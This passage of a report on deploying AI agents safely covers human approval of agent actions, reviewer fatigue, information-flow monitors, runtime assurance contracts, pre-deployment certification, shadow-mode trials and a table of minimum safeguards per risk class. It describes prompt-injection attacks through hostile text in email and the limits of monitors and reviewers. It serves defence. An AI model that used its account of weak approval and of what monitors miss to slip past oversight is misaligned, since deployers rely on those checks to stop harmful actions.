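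Trained staff might do better than unpaid volunteers from social media. They might also do worse, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas a real reviewer may see a thousand harmless requests before an unsafe one. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people become used to consent prompts and accept them with little thought. There still seem to be no good field data on how often office workers approve harmful agent actions. The closest evidence is probably Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its coding agent stop approving individual actions in many sessions.

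A reviewer can catch an error only if the screen shows it or they can check the facts elsewhere. They also need enough time and the authority to refuse. A clerk can detect a forged invoice by comparing its bank account with the one in the supplier's contract, but can't meaningfully review a payment if the screen shows only "Pay invoice 4471?" and there are 200 more to approve before lunch.

A deployer can measure how often reviewers wrongly approve requests by planting harmless test requests among the real ones. By the rule of three, the reviewers would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that they miss fewer than 1%. Few offices will manage that, which is a good reason not to rely on approval alone.

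Fewer approval requests should help. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command-line program for agents that tracks where information goes and requests approval only when a flow looks unsafe. In 39 of the 45 runs in which the hostile text reached the model, the program's first request concerned the attack. On average, it had made 1.2 requests by the time a refusal blocked the attack, compared with 4.1 in a loosely restricted sandbox. At 33 seconds per decision, reviewing 50 requests a day takes 28 minutes, while reviewing five takes less than three minutes.

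### Detection and recovery

Monitoring software can stop some unsafe actions that reviewers miss. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that traces which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when allowed to block actions, it reduced the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor can only enforce restrictions that someone has written down, so it wouldn't stop a foolish action that nobody had forbidden.

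Detection after the fact can still lower a use from class 4 to class 3, because class 4 depends on how many people suffer severe harm before someone intervenes. Suppose a coding agent maintains software for 500 clinics. If every change first runs for a day at one clinic with 40 patients, and the system restores the old version when errors appear, one fault should harm at most 40 people. This works only if the harm shows up within a day and the agent can't skip the trial. The trial can't lower the use below class 3, since one of those 40 patients could die before anyone notices the fault.

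### Permission that depends on current evidence

A class is based on what the deployer knew when it approved a use, but conditions can change during a task. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "Runtime Assurance Contract" that lets an agent take a consequential action only while every mandatory check passes. If a check fails or its result is unknown, the agent must try again, hand over to another component or a person, wait, or stop.

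For example, an agent that prepares a medication order must fetch a new list of the patient's medicines if its current one is out of date. A qualified clinician must then approve the order, and if none is available before the deadline, the order waits. The approval lapses if the order changes afterwards. These rules would prevent an organisation from counting an overloaded or absent reviewer as a safeguard.

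Zabolotnii objects to a single trust score because good results in one area can hide a serious warning in another. In one vendor's example, the software quarantines a message only if its score reaches 0.6, but an 85% likelihood that the message is asking for login details adds only 0.38.

The contract is a sensible specification, but the evidence for it is still weak, and nobody has shown that it prevents harm in real work. Zabolotnii tested it on invented cases, mainly in coding. When another company's model wrote new cases without seeing the system, the checks missed 16 of the 62 faults they were supposed to catch. A well-tuned score made the same errors, because no rule for combining checks can make up for a missing check. In a separate test, a conventional system with the same capabilities performed just as well.

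*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes certifying an agent before it starts work. The paper's "operational envelope" states which actions the agent may take, which subjects it may handle, which rules and laws it must follow, and how independently it may act. Software then generates tests from a structured description of the industry's regulations. The agent receives a certificate marked "approved", "conditional" or "rejected".

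In a pilot, these tests covered 48.3% of the relevant regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around imaginary users. Their advantage over simply asking a model to write tests wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pilot measured coverage, not whether certified agents caused less harm.

Tuan and Sanyal's test at a Vietnamese bank is more persuasive, although it is only one case. They ran an agent in shadow mode, where it processed cases but its decisions did not take effect. The agent handled 27 customers correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank would have been liable for those errors if the agent had been live. Shadow mode is cheap compared with a certificate, and any class 3 use that makes decisions could start with it.

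### Moving the email agent down a class

Suppose a sales manager's email agent is in class 3 because the inbox receives password-reset messages. The easiest improvement is to register the manager's other accounts to a second address that the agent can't open. The reset messages then never reach the agent, and it can still do almost all of its work.

The company can then restrict recipients, images and links, and have the manager approve messages to new addresses. The agent can move to class 2 if the company could recover from a leaked sales contract or a forged payment request. The second address provides most of the protection, since the experiment with volunteers suggests that the manager might approve a quarter of the harmful requests.

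If the agent sends 50 messages a day and ten go to new addresses, approving those ten takes five or six minutes. The delay could matter more, because a potential customer who writes on Saturday may get no answer until Monday and may have bought from someone else by then.

People who can't move their accounts to another address could let the agent write only summaries and drafts. This also puts the agent in class 2, but the manager would then have to check and send all 50 messages. A separating design such as CaMeL would leave more of the sending to the agent, but the agent would fail at many other tasks. If the GPT-4.1 results carried over to this inbox, it would complete 38 tasks in 100 instead of 83. It would have the most trouble with requests such as "do whatever this customer asks", because the plan depends on text that a stranger wrote. An agent restricted to class 1 could do little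 more than sort mail into folders.

### Minimum safeguards for each class

Most of these measures do little for the symptom-advice and companion chatbots, which have no tools to restrict. Their providers have to limit what the chatbots write, for example by using clinician-checked replies when a user describes an emergency. They also have to give users a quick way to reach a person. In every class, systems that rank or select people also need to be tested for discrimination.

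The following minimum safeguards are based on the evidence and the classification procedure, and no standard or law prescribes them. Each class also requires the safeguards for the classes below it.

| Class | Minimum safeguards | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | A responsible person, a record of outputs and an easy way to correct them | A trial on real work, and a check of everything that uses the output |
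| 2. Moderate | Only the necessary tools and data; limits on spending and recipients that software outside the model enforces | An error rate from realistic cases and a test of every limit; for open input, deliberate attacks as well |
| 3. Severe | For agents, separation of strangers' text from irreversible actions, and informed approval of exceptions; for chatbots, checked emergency replies and access to a person | Attacks by people outside the development team who adapt to the safeguards; planted errors that test reviewers; a period in shadow mode for uses that make decisions |
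| 4. Mass | Gradual release, automatic shutdown, and no route by which strangers' text can change live systems without an independent check | An outside assessment, and rehearsals of shutdown and recovery that the deployer repeats after every major change |
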